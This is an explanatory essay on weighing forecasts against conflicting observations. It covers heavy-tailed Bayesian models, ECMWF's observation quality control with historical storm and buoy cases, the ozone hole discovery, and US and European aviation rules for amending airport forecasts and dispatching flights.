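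As a precaution, analysts often make the vague part as informative as a single patient. In the same trial, the old data did then lose their influence, but under extreme conflict the false-positive rate still approached 1 because the vague part pulled the estimate towards its own centre. Ratta and colleagues therefore recommend a very wide vague part after all, provided that the analyst chooses its weight and variance together. In the temperature example, widening the vague spread from 20 °C to 2,000 °C requires cutting the starting odds on the forecast from 4:1 to 1:25. The reading of 14 °C then leaves the odds about even, as before. However, the analyst can no longer interpret the weight as the chance of a conflict, which is what made it attractive to discuss at the planning stage.

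Some methods set the weight only after the data are in. One method in *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) gives the vague part the smallest weight at which the new results no longer conflict with the mixture. The analyst can still fix this rule in advance. The rule discounts only the older results, so anyone who adopts it has already decided to doubt those rather than the new ones.

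### Where the theory holds and where it fails

Most of the mathematical results describe what happens in the limit, as a conflict grows without bound, and many concern *regression*, which means fitting a line or similar relationship to data. O'Hagan and Pericchi warned that the proofs they reviewed did not come close to covering the complicated models in routine use. Later work has extended those proofs and shown more precisely when heavy tails fail to help.

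In *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models*, Gagnon (2025) fitted lines to 20 invented data points and moved the last one further and further away. With normal errors the line followed the stray point, but with Student *t* errors it returned to fitting the other 19. This protection holds only if the share of outliers is below about 1/(*ν* + 1), where *ν* is the degrees of freedom of the errors. That limit is one in eleven for 10 degrees of freedom and one in five for 4. When Gagnon moved three of the 20 points together, the model with 10 degrees of freedom did about as badly as the normal one.

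The limit arises partly because a regression usually has to estimate the size of the errors from the same data. Under a Student *t* model, even a rejected outlier makes the errors seem larger. Some distributions with still heavier tails avoid this effect and tolerate outliers in up to half the data. The effect does not arise in the thermometer example because we fixed both scales beforehand.

A more basic difference from the 20-point case is that a forecast and a single reading that disagree have no majority. Gagnon's proofs apply only when the sources that agree dominate those that conflict. With only two sources, the answer depends entirely on the assumed tails, which is why swapping them reversed it. A third source can make the assumption much less important. When both sources had heavy tails, the odds were about 7 to 1 in favour of the thermometer at 0 °C. If a second, independent thermometer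 with equally heavy tails reads 19 °C, the odds become several hundred to one against the reading of 0 °C.

Heavy tails also can't protect against a source that greatly overstates its accuracy. Gagnon's 2023 paper distinguishes a prior centred in the wrong place from one with far too small a spread. Student *t* priors correct for a wrong centre, though only partially and rather slowly. They fail when the spread is far too small, because narrowing the scale eventually concentrates all the probability, including the tails, at one point. If our forecaster claimed a scale of a thousandth of a degree, her 20 °C would be favoured over the thermometer's 14 °C by more than a thousand to one, even under a *t* prior with 3 degrees of freedom.

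Gagnon proposed a distribution with flat tails that handles both kinds of conflict, but its total probability is infinite, so an analyst can use it only with enough data. He also assumed that the data could be trusted, which he acknowledged was a strong assumption. An analyst can use his results to discard a bad forecast in favour of good observations, but not to establish that the observations are good.

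This protection makes our estimates less precise on ordinary days. *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression* (Gagnon and Hayashi, 2022) describes a trade-off between robustness and efficiency that the degrees of freedom control. In the original case, if the thermometer's errors really are normal, a reading of 14 °C justifies an estimate with a spread of 0.89 °C, but treating the thermometer as heavy-tailed widens this to about 1.9 °C. In his simulations of conflicting priors, Gagnon found 4 degrees of freedom a reasonable balance, but that is a default for people without a better record to use.

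Heavy tails on the measured outcome may not help if the error is in the information used to predict it. Pia and Vanhatalo (2026), in *On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models*, studied models that predict counts, such as the number of animals in an area, from environmental measurements. They proved that such models can withstand an absurd count but still fail when a predictor has an absurd value. Multiplying an enormous value by any coefficient other than zero gives an impossible count, so the model estimates with great certainty that the predictor has no effect.

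Their real example was a survey of polar bears in the Kara Sea, where one corrupted satellite image strongly affected the results. They again use a mixture, which lets the model set aside an observation with a corrupted predictor. Results were better for moderate errors, where even the existing heavy-tailed models did much better than the plain one.

Walsh (2025), in *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering*, explains that an ordinary Kalman filter, which tracks a changing quantity, adjusts too far after an outlier because it assumes normal errors and so can account for the outlier only by moving its estimate. In his example of an object moving at constant speed, its estimates often stayed off well after the bad measurement. In simulations for the US Naval Undersea Warfare Center, all four robust filters Walsh tested did better than the Kalman filter when there were outliers,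 and his own was the most consistent.

But his filter allows for gross errors only in the measurements, not for sudden changes in the object's motion. If a submarine turns sharply, the first measurement after the turn looks like a sensor failure, and such a filter will tend to discount it. Using a heavy-tailed distribution for the motion as well allows for both explanations, but one surprising measurement may not be enough to choose between them. The next few measurements usually settle it, since a submarine that has turned will keep appearing on its new course.

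## Deciding whether a surprising observation is wrong

In the last 47 days of 2008, the European weather centre ECMWF received about 5.4 million pressure readings from land stations, or some 114,000 a day. That was too many for staff to contact the station each time a reading disagreed with the forecast. ECMWF therefore relies on automatic rules and warnings, and its scientists look for the cause of a problem only when a warning suggests it could affect the forecasts.

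### The route of a reading

ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), the manual for the forecasting system that the centre has run since 12 May 2026, describes the checks in order. Suppose a land station reports its air pressure. The software first checks that the report is complete, including the station's altitude, because pressure near sea level falls by about 1 hectopascal (hPa) for every 8 metres of height. (The average at sea level is about 1,013 hPa.)

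The software then checks the observation against an exclusion list, which covers instruments that have failed, new ones that the centre isn't ready to use, and stations whose recent readings have been very noisy or biased compared with the forecast. Analysts review the list every month and test changes in trial runs of the model. ECMWF's *Interpretation of data selection information* warns that a listed station is not necessarily a poor one. The model may be causing the difference, or the station may stand on a coast or steep slope that the model's grid cannot represent. New stations also start on the list, and the centre monitors their readings for a while before using them.

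The next step is the *background check*, named after the meteorologists' term for the short-range forecast that the new readings will update. The software calculates the standardised departure, as in the thermometer case. By default, it labels a temperature reading "probably correct" if the departure is above 3, "probably incorrect" above 4 and "incorrect" above 5. For pressure, the limits are 3.5, 5 and 6. The software rejects most readings only if they are labelled "incorrect", and since 2009 the centre has used much looser limits for many instruments.

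In the thermometer case the combined spread was 2.24 °C, so by default a reading would be rejected only if it differed from the forecast by more than 11.2 °C, and the reading of 14 °C would pass.

The software then removes duplicates and, where reports are crowded, keeps about one surface report in each box 17 km wide. The remaining readings go into data assimilation, which can still reduce the weight of any that fit badly. The result, called the *analysis*, is the starting point for the next forecast.

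### How much influence an outlier keeps

Before September 2009, very surprising readings rarely reached the analysis. Tavolato and Isaksen (2014), in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control*, explain that the centre typically rejected a surface pressure reading if it differed from the forecast by more than about 4 hPa. This limit was six times the combined error spread of about 0.7 hPa, since an automatic station and the short-range forecast each had an error spread of around 0.5 hPa. The limit varied with the error spreads that the centre assumed. An earlier newsletter article, Tavolato and Isaksen (2010), *Huber norm quality control in the IFS*, gives a limit of about 6 hPa, while the 2014 paper's table lists 2.6 hPa for land stations.

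The older error model divided readings into good ones, whose errors were normally distributed, and gross errors, which were equally likely to take any value within a wide range. A gross error therefore carried no information about the weather. The software used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that a reading was a gross error, and reduced the reading's influence by that percentage. A reading with an 80% probability of being a gross error kept 20% of its influence.

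The *Huber distribution* follows the normal curve up to a transition point. Beyond it, the probability falls exponentially, much more slowly than under the normal curve, and a reading's influence on the estimate stays constant.

The table compares the two. It assumes that 1% of readings are gross errors, distributed evenly over a range of 20 error spreads, and that the Huber curve has its transition point at one error spread. Each figure is the reading's pull as a share of the pull it would have if all errors were normal.

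| Distance from the estimate (error spreads) | Older model | Huber distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 99% | 50% |
| 3 | 90% | 33% |
| 4 | 21% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 20% |
| 8 | almost 0 | 13% |

Under the older model, a reading went from nearly full influence to almost none between 3 and 5 error spreads. The Huber distribution starts reducing the influence earlier but never removes it. ECMWF partly made up for the lower influence of moderate outliers by cutting the assumed error spreads by 20% on average, since the spread now had to describe only the good readings in the centre.

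Tavolato and Isaksen based the change on 18 months of departures. The number of departures kept falling roughly exponentially as their size increased, so most outliers still had some connection with the weather. If most had been gross errors of the older kind, departures of eight error spreads would have been about as common as departures of five. They suggest that automation explains this. An automatic station doesn't swap two digits or record east as west, and if it breaks, it usually sends wrong readings constantly, so the exclusion list can deal with it.

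They acknowledge that some of the large departures must come from bad forecasts, so their data do not prove that observation errors follow a Huber distribution. The case for using that distribution depends mainly on whether the analyses improved.

ECMWF introduced the new scheme on 8 September 2009 for most readings from weather balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys and land stations. It also relaxed the background check from about 5 to about 15 standard deviations, which still catches impossible readings such as a temperature of absolute zero. In the trial at the end of 2008, the share of land pressure readings that the software rejected fell from 0.58% to 0.19%, while the share that it used at less than a quarter of their normal weight rose from 0.11% to 0.42%. The combined share hardly changed, but most of these readings now had some influence.

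In a three-month test, forecasts were slightly better for Europe and the northern hemisphere and no different for the southern hemisphere. Outliers are too rare to change an average much, so the main benefit should appear in extreme weather.

### The French storm of 27 December 1999

The storm Martin reached the French coast on 27 December 1999. At 18:00 UTC a weather station reported a pressure of 963.5 hPa. ECMWF's forecasting system had made the storm too weak and put it in the wrong place, and so did ERA-Interim, a later reconstruction of past weather that used the older quality control. *How does 4D-Var handle Nonlinearity and non-Gaussianity?* (Fisher) gives the lowest pressure in that reconstruction as 970 hPa. The reconstruction's pressure at the station was higher because the storm's centre was misplaced. *Variational Quality Control* (Holm, 2014) gives it as 977 hPa, which is 13.5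 hPa above the reported value.

The older scheme rejected this reading and most of the other pressure readings near the storm's centre. Yet the readings from neighbouring stations agreed with one another, and meteorologists who analysed the map by hand found that all the French observations were correct. The rejections left the storm too weak and too far east.

When Tavolato and Isaksen repeated the analysis with the new scheme, every station kept at least 16% of its normal weight. The storm's centre moved west, towards the lowest readings, and its lowest pressure fell to 968 hPa. The largest pressure change on the map was 5.6 hPa.

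The agreement between stations mattered because the software recalculates the weights several times during each analysis. Each low reading pulled the estimate down a little. That made the other low readings less surprising, so they gained weight and pulled it down further. When only one station is faulty, its neighbours' readings don't pull the estimate towards the faulty reading in this way.

Better quality control helped little with the storm Lothar, which had crossed France a day earlier. The lowest reported pressure was 962.4 hPa. ERA-Interim had 978.0 hPa, and the new scheme lowered this only to 976.9 hPa. A finer grid lowered it to 974.3 hPa, still almost 12 hPa too high. Much of that gap was presumably representation error, since the grid was too coarse for such a small, intense storm.

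A reading can also affect forecasts far from where it was taken. In early June 2008, several weather centres produced exceptionally bad five-day forecasts for Europe. ECMWF traced its own failure to the rejection of balloon and aircraft readings over North America, most of which were just outside the rejection limits. The new scheme used them all, and the forecast improved drastically.

### When the readings were at fault

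From March to May 2007, Chinese aircraft reported temperatures above freezing with the wrong sign. An aircraft in 12 °C air would have reported −12 °C, an error of 24 degrees. These readings produced one of the few nearly flat tails in Tavolato and Isaksen's data, so the older error model would have described them fairly well.

Many of the land pressure readings that were 5 to 10 error spreads above the forecast came from alpine valleys, where the barometers may have been accurate. The model's terrain smooths out narrow valleys, so these stations are below the model's ground level, where the pressure is higher. Accepting their readings would have raised the model's pressure because of this height difference rather than a forecast error. ECMWF excludes them by comparing each station's height with the model's terrain.

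Looser limits let in a more harmful error in the Antarctic. An isolated station there reported its pressure every hour with an almost constant error of 18 hPa, very likely because its recorded altitude was wrong. Near sea level, an altitude mistake of about 150 metres would cause an error that large. For about a week of the test, even the relaxed check rejected almost all the station's readings. Then the gap between the readings and the forecast narrowed slightly, and the check accepted a few.

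Each of these readings had only a small weight, but they came every hour with the same error, so together they moved the analysis. The next forecast then started closer to the faulty readings, so the next batch was less surprising and got more weight. After four more analyses, the forecast had moved about 8 hPa towards the station's readings.

A separate scheme for correcting biased stations then took effect, but by that time it could find only about half of the error, so it subtracted 9 hPa and left the analysis about 9 hPa too low. The scheme handled biases of up to 15 hPa, and the developers had forgotten to raise this limit when they relaxed the background check. With a limit of 25 hPa, the scheme removed a bias of 17 hPa and the problem disappeared. The developers noticed the error only because they had another analysis for comparison.

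A similar failure affected a real forecast in May 2023. Tropical cyclone Mocha was strengthening in the Bay of Bengal when ECMWF's forecasts suddenly made it much weaker, a day before it reached land. Magnusson, Dahoui and Prates, in *Predicting tropical cyclone Mocha in the Bay of Bengal*, traced the error to one buoy in the cyclone's path that had reported rising pressure when it should have been falling. Quality control flagged the readings as problematic, but they were still used to some degree, and because the buoy reported hourly, several entered the analysis. Leaving the buoy out restored a stronger cyclone.

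Both schemes can therefore fail badly. Tight limits rejected the correct readings of Martin, and loose limits accepted a buoy's incorrect readings of Mocha, so we can't decide whether an observation is wrong only from how far it departs from the forecast.

### Evidence from outside the forecast

Readings from independent neighbouring stations are often the best evidence. If 1% of readings contain gross errors and the faults are unrelated, the chance that three particular stations are all wrong is one in a million. In the Paris tampering case, the absence of a spike at other stations counted strongly against the airport's reading. But agreement is weaker evidence when the readings could share the same fault. Readings from fifty Chinese aircraft with the same sign error would have agreed despite all being wrong, and twelve hourly readings from one Antarctic station amounted to only one piece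 of evidence.

An instrument's history can show whether it has made similar errors before. An 18 hPa gap between forecast and observation that hardly changes from week to week is unlikely to be caused by weather. A clean record is weaker evidence that the instrument is right, since the buoy in Cyclone Mocha's path had worked without problems until the cyclone reached it. Replacing the instrument is a more direct test, because the gap should disappear if the old one was faulty.

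A known fault is most convincing as an explanation when it predicts the pattern of the errors as well as their existence. If aircraft wrongly report temperatures above 0°C with a minus sign, their readings below freezing should be correct, and the error in the wrong readings should be twice the true temperature. Anyone can check both predictions against other readings. Saying only that the sensor must have malfunctioned gives no specific prediction to check, and could explain away any surprising observation.

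The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole shows how hard these tests can be to apply. In the popular version, NASA's satellite measured the hole first, but its software discarded the low readings, so British scientists discovered the hole using ground instruments. A NASA scientist who had not worked on the ozone data helped spread this story by repeating it in a television interview.

RealClimate (2017), a website run by climate scientists, gives a different account based on statements by Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, who worked on the satellite data. The software marked very low values as suspect but did not delete them. When the team began processing the October 1983 data in August 1984, they noticed a large increase in marked values and investigated it.

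The NASA team reasonably suspected the satellite sensor first and compared its readings with ground measurements. The only Antarctic measurements publicly available at the time came from the South Pole and showed about 300 Dobson units, the usual measure of the total ozone overhead. According to RealClimate, this cast doubt on the much lower satellite values. The British Antarctic Survey had measurements that would have supported the satellite readings, but the team did not have access to them.

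The satellite's calibration was also a problem. It assumed that the ozone at different heights would be fairly close to one of several standard patterns, none of which had very low ozone. Measurements were harder to interpret the further the real atmosphere was from these patterns, so the very low readings, which were the most important, were also the least certain.

Joseph Farman's team at the British Antarctic Survey could test whether their instrument was at fault. By 1984 they had new instruments, which gave the same low range of values as the year before, according to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*. They published their results in May 1985. In August, Bhartia presented a satellite image of the ozone hole at a meeting in Prague. He could do this because NASA had kept the suspect readings. Bhartia (2018) later compared the discovery to a "black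 swan", a very improbable event with a major effect.

Another set of very low Antarctic ozone readings, from the Dumont d'Urville station in 1958, turned out to be wrong. Observers had derived them from photographic plates of light from the sky, the moon and two stars. *Antarctic total ozone in 1958* found that the readings disagreed with measurements from a more standard ozone instrument in the same year, with the behaviour of the present-day ozone hole, and with meteorology and theory. Because readings were low in both 1958 and 1983, it took comparisons with other instruments to tell the two cases apart.

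### When a forecast screens its own evidence

The background check is partly circular because it uses the forecast to judge the readings meant to correct it. Suppose an unexpected cold front lowers the temperature in the invented town to 5 °C. The gap of 15 °C between the forecast and the thermometer reading exceeds the rejection limit of 11.2 °C, so the software discards the reading. Adding a hundred more thermometers would not help if the software checked each one separately against the same forecast and discarded them all. The next forecast would then start from the same mistake, and the software would reject the next readings too.

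Using the forecast to check observations is still reasonable most of the time, because the forecast draws on many earlier observations. It becomes a problem when the forecast is much worse than usual and the software doesn't allow for that. The limit on departures is then still based on the small error spread of an ordinary day, even though large departures may be the only sign that this day is different.

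Screening can also make a wrong error model look right. Tavolato and Isaksen examined 640,543 temperature readings from one type of weather balloon and found that large departures from the forecast were much more common than under a normal distribution. The older screening scheme had removed about 1.5% of the readings, including most of those that contradicted the normal model, and the departures of the remaining 630,794 followed the normal curve closely.

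Accepting readings can also lead to circular reasoning, as with the Antarctic station. Its faulty readings changed the forecast until it agreed with them, and this agreement then looked like evidence that the readings were sound.

Several precautions help avoid discarding correct observations. One is to assume a larger forecast error where the forecast is uncertain, such as near the centre of a cyclone. ECMWF does this by running a set of parallel analyses. Another is to compare neighbouring stations with one another before rejecting any of them. A version of this method had the same effect on the 1999 storms as the Huber distribution. It also helps to keep the rejected readings so that someone can check them for clusters. Ten rejections around one low-pressure centre suggest a bad forecast, whereas ten scattered over Europe are probably faulty readings.

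ECMWF's latest system reduces the circularity in another way. It improves each analysis in several rounds, and it used to run the background check only in the first, against the original forecast. Since the May 2026 upgrade, it has by default repeated the screening against the latest estimate. The system can then accept a reading it had rejected if other observations have moved the estimate towards that reading. This can't help if the check has rejected all the readings that would have moved the estimate.

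### Quality control in 2026

ECMWF has used the Huber distribution for conventional observations since 2009, according to the data assimilation volume of its *IFS Documentation* (2026). But the choice has been controversial within the centre. In a March 2024 lecture, *In situ and actively sensed observations plus observation quality control*, Healy (2024) used the Mocha buoy as an example and asked whether the centre should return to the more cautious older model. He described the debate as ongoing and said that the next upgrade would start reducing the weight of outliers in the first round of the analysis. The upgrade of 12 November 2024 included changes to this part of the quality control (ECMWF, 2025).

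Other forecasting systems handle surprising readings differently. *Implementation of the Online Quality Control Technique* (Wu, Aksoy and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for the American hurricane forecasting system that excludes readings with outlying standardised departures, partly because very large departures require corrections that the method of combining readings and forecast does not handle well. JCSDA's *Generic QC Filters*, the guide to an American software package for data assimilation, describes a check that calculates the probability of a gross error. The software can save this probability to use later when it compares the reading with its neighbours, or it can reject the reading at once.

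AI weather models still need these checks. ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 178* (2024) explains that AIFS, the centre's AI forecasting system, and similar systems learn from reconstructions of past weather and start their forecasts from a conventional analysis. AIFS learns to predict the next analysis, six hours later, from the current one, and repeats that step to forecast further ahead (ECMWF, 2026). Its forecasts therefore depend on earlier decisions about which readings to use. If a faulty buoy weakens a cyclone in the analysis, AIFS starts with the weakened cyclone, just as the conventional model does. And if quality control wrongly rejected readings from past storms, AIFS may have learned from reconstructions in which those storms were too weak.

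By early 2024, ECMWF had also begun exploring whether an AI system could learn and forecast directly from observations, without a conventional analysis. Such a system would avoid the analysis's mistakes but also lose its quality control, so it would need another way to handle observations with a wrong sign or a misrecorded altitude. Testing it on ordinary days would reveal little about how well it handled a storm like Martin.

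## When to amend a forecast, and which source governs a flight

People often have to act before anyone knows whether the forecast or the observation is right. Written aviation rules cover two such decisions. Forecasters must decide whether to replace an airport forecast that no longer matches the weather, and airlines must decide whether a flight may leave when their sources disagree about the weather at the destination.

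### The airport forecast and the airport report

An airport forecast, or TAF (terminal aerodrome forecast), gives the wind, visibility, weather and cloud expected within five miles of the runways. In the United States, the National Weather Service issues a new one every six hours. Each normally covers 24 hours, or 30 at some international airports. An airport weather report, or METAR, gives the conditions the station has just measured. Stations usually send one every hour and add special reports when the weather changes sharply. The forecast and the report have very similar formats, according to CFI Notebook's *Terminal Aerodrome Forecast (TAF)*, so they are easy to compare element by element.

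Many of the rules concern the *ceiling*, the lowest height at which cloud, together with any cloud below it, covers at least five-eighths of the sky. A pilot landing on instruments must see the runway or its lights before going below a set height, so a low ceiling or poor visibility can make it impossible to land. American rules give visibility in statute miles (1.6 km each).

A local forecast office typically looks after six or seven airports, and its forecaster has other duties. FLYING, an aviation magazine, explains that software compares each airport's forecast with its latest report. The software shows each element of the forecast in green if it matches the report, and in yellow or red if the difference is near or beyond the limit for an amendment. The forecaster then decides whether to amend the forecast.

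### When an amendment is due

The National Weather Service's October 2024 instruction gives two grounds for amending a forecast. The first is that conditions have crossed a set threshold, or are about to, and the forecaster expects them to stay there for at least 30 minutes. The second is that new information, such as a new weather model run, puts the expected conditions in a different category, especially in the next one to six hours. The second ground requires no conflicting observation, and the service wants forecasters to amend before the weather reaches a threshold if they can.

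The 30 minutes refer to how long the forecaster expects the conditions to last, so she doesn't have to wait 30 minutes before amending. If she sees a wide bank of fog reach the runway, she should amend the forecast at once, because she already expects the fog to stay.

These are the default thresholds:

| Element | Grounds for an amendment |
|---|---|
| Ceiling | It crosses 200, 600, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 feet |
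| Visibility | It crosses ½, 2, 3 or 5 miles |
| Average wind speed | It differs from the forecast by 10 knots or more, and the old or new speed is at least 12 knots |
| Gusts | They differ from the forecast by 10 knots or more |
| Thunderstorms, freezing precipitation, ice pellets | They occur although the forecast left them out, or fail to occur although it included them |
| Wind shear (a sharp change of wind with height) below 2,000 feet, away from storms | The same as for thunderstorms |

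Some airports have higher or additional thresholds. The service reviews the ceiling and visibility limits every 28 days against the published landing procedures, so they reflect what matters to pilots and airports rather than the usual size of the forecaster's errors. A forecaster who predicts a ceiling of 9,000 feet has no reason to amend if the station reports 3,500, but she does if she predicts 1,000 feet and it reports 900. The standardised departure described earlier would rank the 5,500-foot error above the 100-foot one, because it doesn't measure their consequences.

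The service also warns forecasters against "chasing the observation", or adjusting the forecast to follow small fluctuations in the reports. FLYING compares this to a student pilot's habit of chasing the needles on the instrument panel. In its example, a brief, unexpected shower lowers the visibility below the forecast value and soon moves away. An amendment wouldn't help, especially if the airport stayed in the same flight category. Automated stations add to the temptation because they are so sensitive that their readings are more likely to fall outside the limits.

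A forecast can also stand if it has the right trend but the wrong timing. If fog forecast to clear at 9:00 is still there at 9:15 but thinning quickly, the forecast will soon be right again, so the forecaster may leave it alone. The service makes an exception for weather that improves sooner than forecast. In that case, it calls an amendment "necessary" in the main text of its instruction but only recommends one in the appendix.

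### A forecast of 2,500 feet and a report of 900

Suppose the forecast for two in the afternoon has a ceiling of 2,500 feet, and the station then reports 900. The ceiling has fallen through the thresholds at 2,000 and 1,000 feet, so the change is large enough for an amendment. Whether the forecaster issues one depends on why the ceiling fell:

- If low cloud has drifted in from the sea and satellite pictures show a lot more behind it, she should amend immediately.
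- If a single shower is crossing the airport and stations upwind still report 2,500 feet, she can expect the ceiling to recover within half an hour and leave the forecast alone.
- If the forecast already had the ceiling dropping to 900 feet at twenty past two, the cloud is merely early, and the forecast may stand.
- If the airport's webcam shows no low cloud, she should suspect the sensor before she changes the forecast.

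An amendment can need a correction. In an example from the National Weather Service's instruction, a forecaster amended the forecast for a Kansas airport at 15:22, and one line gave a wind from 110 degrees at zero knots, which is impossible because still air has no direction. At 16:02 the forecaster issued a correction that changed the speed to five knots. The correction kept the amendment's period of validity, whereas a new amendment would have covered only the time left in the forecast period.

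These labels help a pilot see whether the forecaster now expects different weather or has only corrected an error. They are less informative at some of the busiest airports. The airports around Chicago, Atlanta and New York get a routine update every two or three hours. According to FLYING, these updates carry the same tag as an amendment, so a pilot there can't tell from the tag whether the weather departed from the forecast or a routine update was due.

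### The European thresholds

*Change and amendment criteria for aerodrome forecast (TAF)*, from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), sets out the European rules as they stood in April 2020. A forecaster in Europe would also amend in the case above, since the ceiling has passed 1,000 feet. But the European limits are different, so the same error can require an amendment on only one side of the Atlantic. The table assumes that the new conditions will last and that the airport has many flights navigating by sight, for which Europe adds limits of 1,500 feet and 5,000 metres.

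| Forecast and observed conditions | United States (default) | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 2,500 ft, then 1,600 ft | Amend (crosses 2,000 ft) | No amendment |
| Ceiling 700 ft, then 500 ft | Amend (crosses 600 ft) | No amendment |
| Ceiling 500 ft, then 400 ft | No amendment | Amend (crosses 500 ft) |
| Visibility 10 km, then 6 km | Amend (crosses 5 miles, or 8 km) | No amendment |
| Visibility 700 m, then 500 m | No amendment | Amend (crosses 600 m) |

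The European scale is finer in thick fog, with limits at 150, 350, 600 and 800 metres, while the American default has only one, at half a mile. The European rules also cover wind direction, which the American list of national thresholds does not. A European forecaster amends the forecast if the direction changes by 60 degrees or more and the wind is at least 10 knots before or after the change. A forecast of 12 knots from 260 degrees needs no amendment for any direction between 210 and 310 degrees. If the forecast is for 8 knots, any direction is acceptable as long as the wind stays below 10 knots, presumably because a wind that light hardly affects which runway an aircraft can use.

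Both systems divide a continuous quantity into bands, so conditions can change within a band without requiring an amendment. A pilot who reads "10 km or more" in a European forecast may reasonably expect a clear day, but the forecaster need not amend it until visibility drops below 5 km, or below 3 km at an airport with few flights navigating by sight.

### Late amendments and needless ones

A forecaster who amends slowly leaves pilots with a forecast that she knows is wrong. If she amends at every change in the reports, many of her amendments will be out of date within minutes. The persistence test balances these two problems. Suppose the ceiling at an airport drops unexpectedly below 1,000 feet 100 times in a few years. Sixty drops last for hours, and the other forty end within half an hour. If the forecaster amends for a brief drop, she has to amend again to restore the old forecast, so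 each brief drop leads to two needless amendments.

| Policy | Amendments issued | Late | Needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend at every drop | 140 | 0 | 80 |
| Wait half an hour every time | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Amend if the forecaster expects the drop to last, and she is right four times in five | 76 | 12 | 16 |

The persistence test avoids most late amendments and most needless ones, but only because this forecaster can usually tell a passing shower from a bank of low cloud. If she were guessing, 30 of her amendments would be late and 40 needless. A weather service could estimate these figures for a real airport from its archive of forecasts and reports.

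The right balance also depends on the consequences of amending too late and of amending needlessly. The National Weather Service tells forecasters that the sooner they amend, the better, because unexpected weather at one airport can spread delays through the whole system. But needless amendments make work for dispatchers. American airlines must generally name an alternate airport, and carry the fuel to reach it, unless the reports and forecasts show a ceiling of at least 2,000 feet and a visibility of at least three miles from an hour before arrival until an hour after. If a forecaster amended the forecast every time the ceiling moved between 1,900 and 2,100 feet, dispatchers would have to keep adding and removing the alternate.

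A late amendment for thick fog is usually much worse than a needless one, since an aircraft already in the air can't take on more fuel. If it is ten times as bad as the pair of needless amendments that follow a brief drop, the forecaster should amend whenever the chance that the fog will last exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. For a ceiling that slips from 3,100 to 2,900 feet, the two mistakes may be about equally bad, and she should then amend only if the drop is more likely than not to last. The service's rule, that the conditions should persist "in the forecaster's estimation", doesn't specify a probability, so she can use a different threshold in each case.

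The forecaster can also add a conditional line to the forecast without changing its main part. A line marked TEMPO means temporary changes are more than 50% likely, each lasting no more than an hour and together filling less than half of the stated period. One marked PROB30 gives a 30% chance of a thunderstorm or precipitation, along with the low cloud or poor visibility that would come with it. These lines describe the uncertainty well, but they can greatly affect whether a flight is allowed to leave.

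### The worse source governs the departure

An airline may use a landing procedure only when the visibility, and sometimes the ceiling, is at or above that procedure's *minimums*. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, lets an airline dispatch a flight under instrument rules only if "weather reports or forecasts, or any combination thereof" indicate that conditions will be at or above the minimums when the aircraft arrives. In a letter to a cargo airline, the FAA (2007) enclosed two older interpretations, 1989-28 and 1990-6, that explain how this rule applies when these sources disagree.

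FAA interpretation 1989-28 concerned a flight to Newark, where the landing procedure required a ceiling of 200 feet and a visibility of half a mile. The main forecast was for a ceiling of 700 feet and a visibility of two miles in fog, with a chance of visibility dropping to a quarter of a mile. The FAA said the airline could not dispatch the flight, because a forecast that allows for weather below the minimums doesn't indicate that the weather will be above them. This holds even if the forecast describes the worse weather with words such as "occasionally", "briefly" or "a chance of".

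Under the FAA's general rule, an airline may dispatch a flight if it can show a combination of reports or forecasts with the weather above minimums at arrival, but not if any combination shows it below minimums. Taken literally, these two provisions conflict when one source shows weather above minimums and another shows it below. The prohibition must take precedence, because otherwise it would never stop a flight for which the airline could find one favourable source. The less favourable source therefore governs, provided that it concerns the time of arrival. A report of fog at six in the morning is poor evidence about a landing at noon, so an airline can dispatch that flight if the fog is forecast to clear by ten.

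Unlike the weighted average in an earlier section, this rule doesn't depend on which source is more accurate. A dispatcher might correctly estimate that the visibility at Newark will be two miles and still have to hold the flight. The rule is designed to prevent arrivals in bad weather, even though it also holds some flights that could have landed. Suppose each of two independent sources misses bad weather 20% of the time. Both will miss it only 4% of the time, so the rule stops 96% of the flights that would have arrived in bad weather. But if each source also has a 5% chance of wrongly showing bad weather, the two together will stop about 10% of the flights that could have landed, and four such sources would stop about 19%.

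The rule is probably also why the National Weather Service is so insistent about improvements that come earlier than forecast. If the fog has gone but the forecast still includes it, airlines may have to keep aircraft on the ground until someone amends the forecast. The service reminds its forecasters that users base decisions on the lowest condition anywhere in a forecast, even if it appears only in a conditional line, and tells them to use such lines as sparingly as possible. It also tells them to know the amendment thresholds but not to write forecasts to satisfy those thresholds.

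### The latest report governs the landing

A different rule applies once the aircraft arrives. The ceiling and visibility in the main body of the latest weather report then control take-offs, landings and instrument approaches. If the latest report from Newark gives two miles, the pilot may land even though the forecast still includes a chance of a quarter of a mile. If the report gives a quarter of a mile, she may not begin the approach, however good the forecast is. (Under a related rule, a pilot who is already on the final approach when a bad report comes in may continue down to the height at which she must see the runway, and land if she sees it.)

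The airlines thought this inconsistent. They argued that if the main body of a report was enough for a landing, the main body of a forecast should be enough for a dispatch. The FAA answered in interpretation 1990-6 that a dispatcher is deciding about a future landing, whereas a pilot on approach is dealing with present conditions. That difference is a good reason to use a forecast for dispatch and a report for landing, but a weaker reason to give a small chance of bad weather the same effect as a firm forecast of it, which was the airlines' main complaint.

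### Warnings that usually don't come true

Interpretation 1990-6 is a letter from the head of the FAA to Robert Aaronson of the Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, which had asked the FAA to withdraw its reading of the rule. The association said the rule made schedules less reliable and forced aircraft to carry extra fuel for distant alternates. It treated the main forecast as the estimate and the conditional phrases as a comment on how uncertain that estimate was. It also argued that dispatchers now had satellite pictures and weather radar, which they lacked when the FAA adopted this reading in 1968.

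The association argued that the conditional warnings were unreliable, citing a study by two scientists, Lerner and Polger. It said the study found no ceiling in 54 to 67% of cases where forecasters had used conditional language about one. The FAA replied that the association had misread the study's table. In those cases the ceiling in the warning had not occurred, but there could have been a different one. Forecasters at the time used conditional phrases only for conditions they thought less than 50% likely. The ceilings occurred in 33 to 46% of cases, so the FAA took the figures as evidence of good forecasting.

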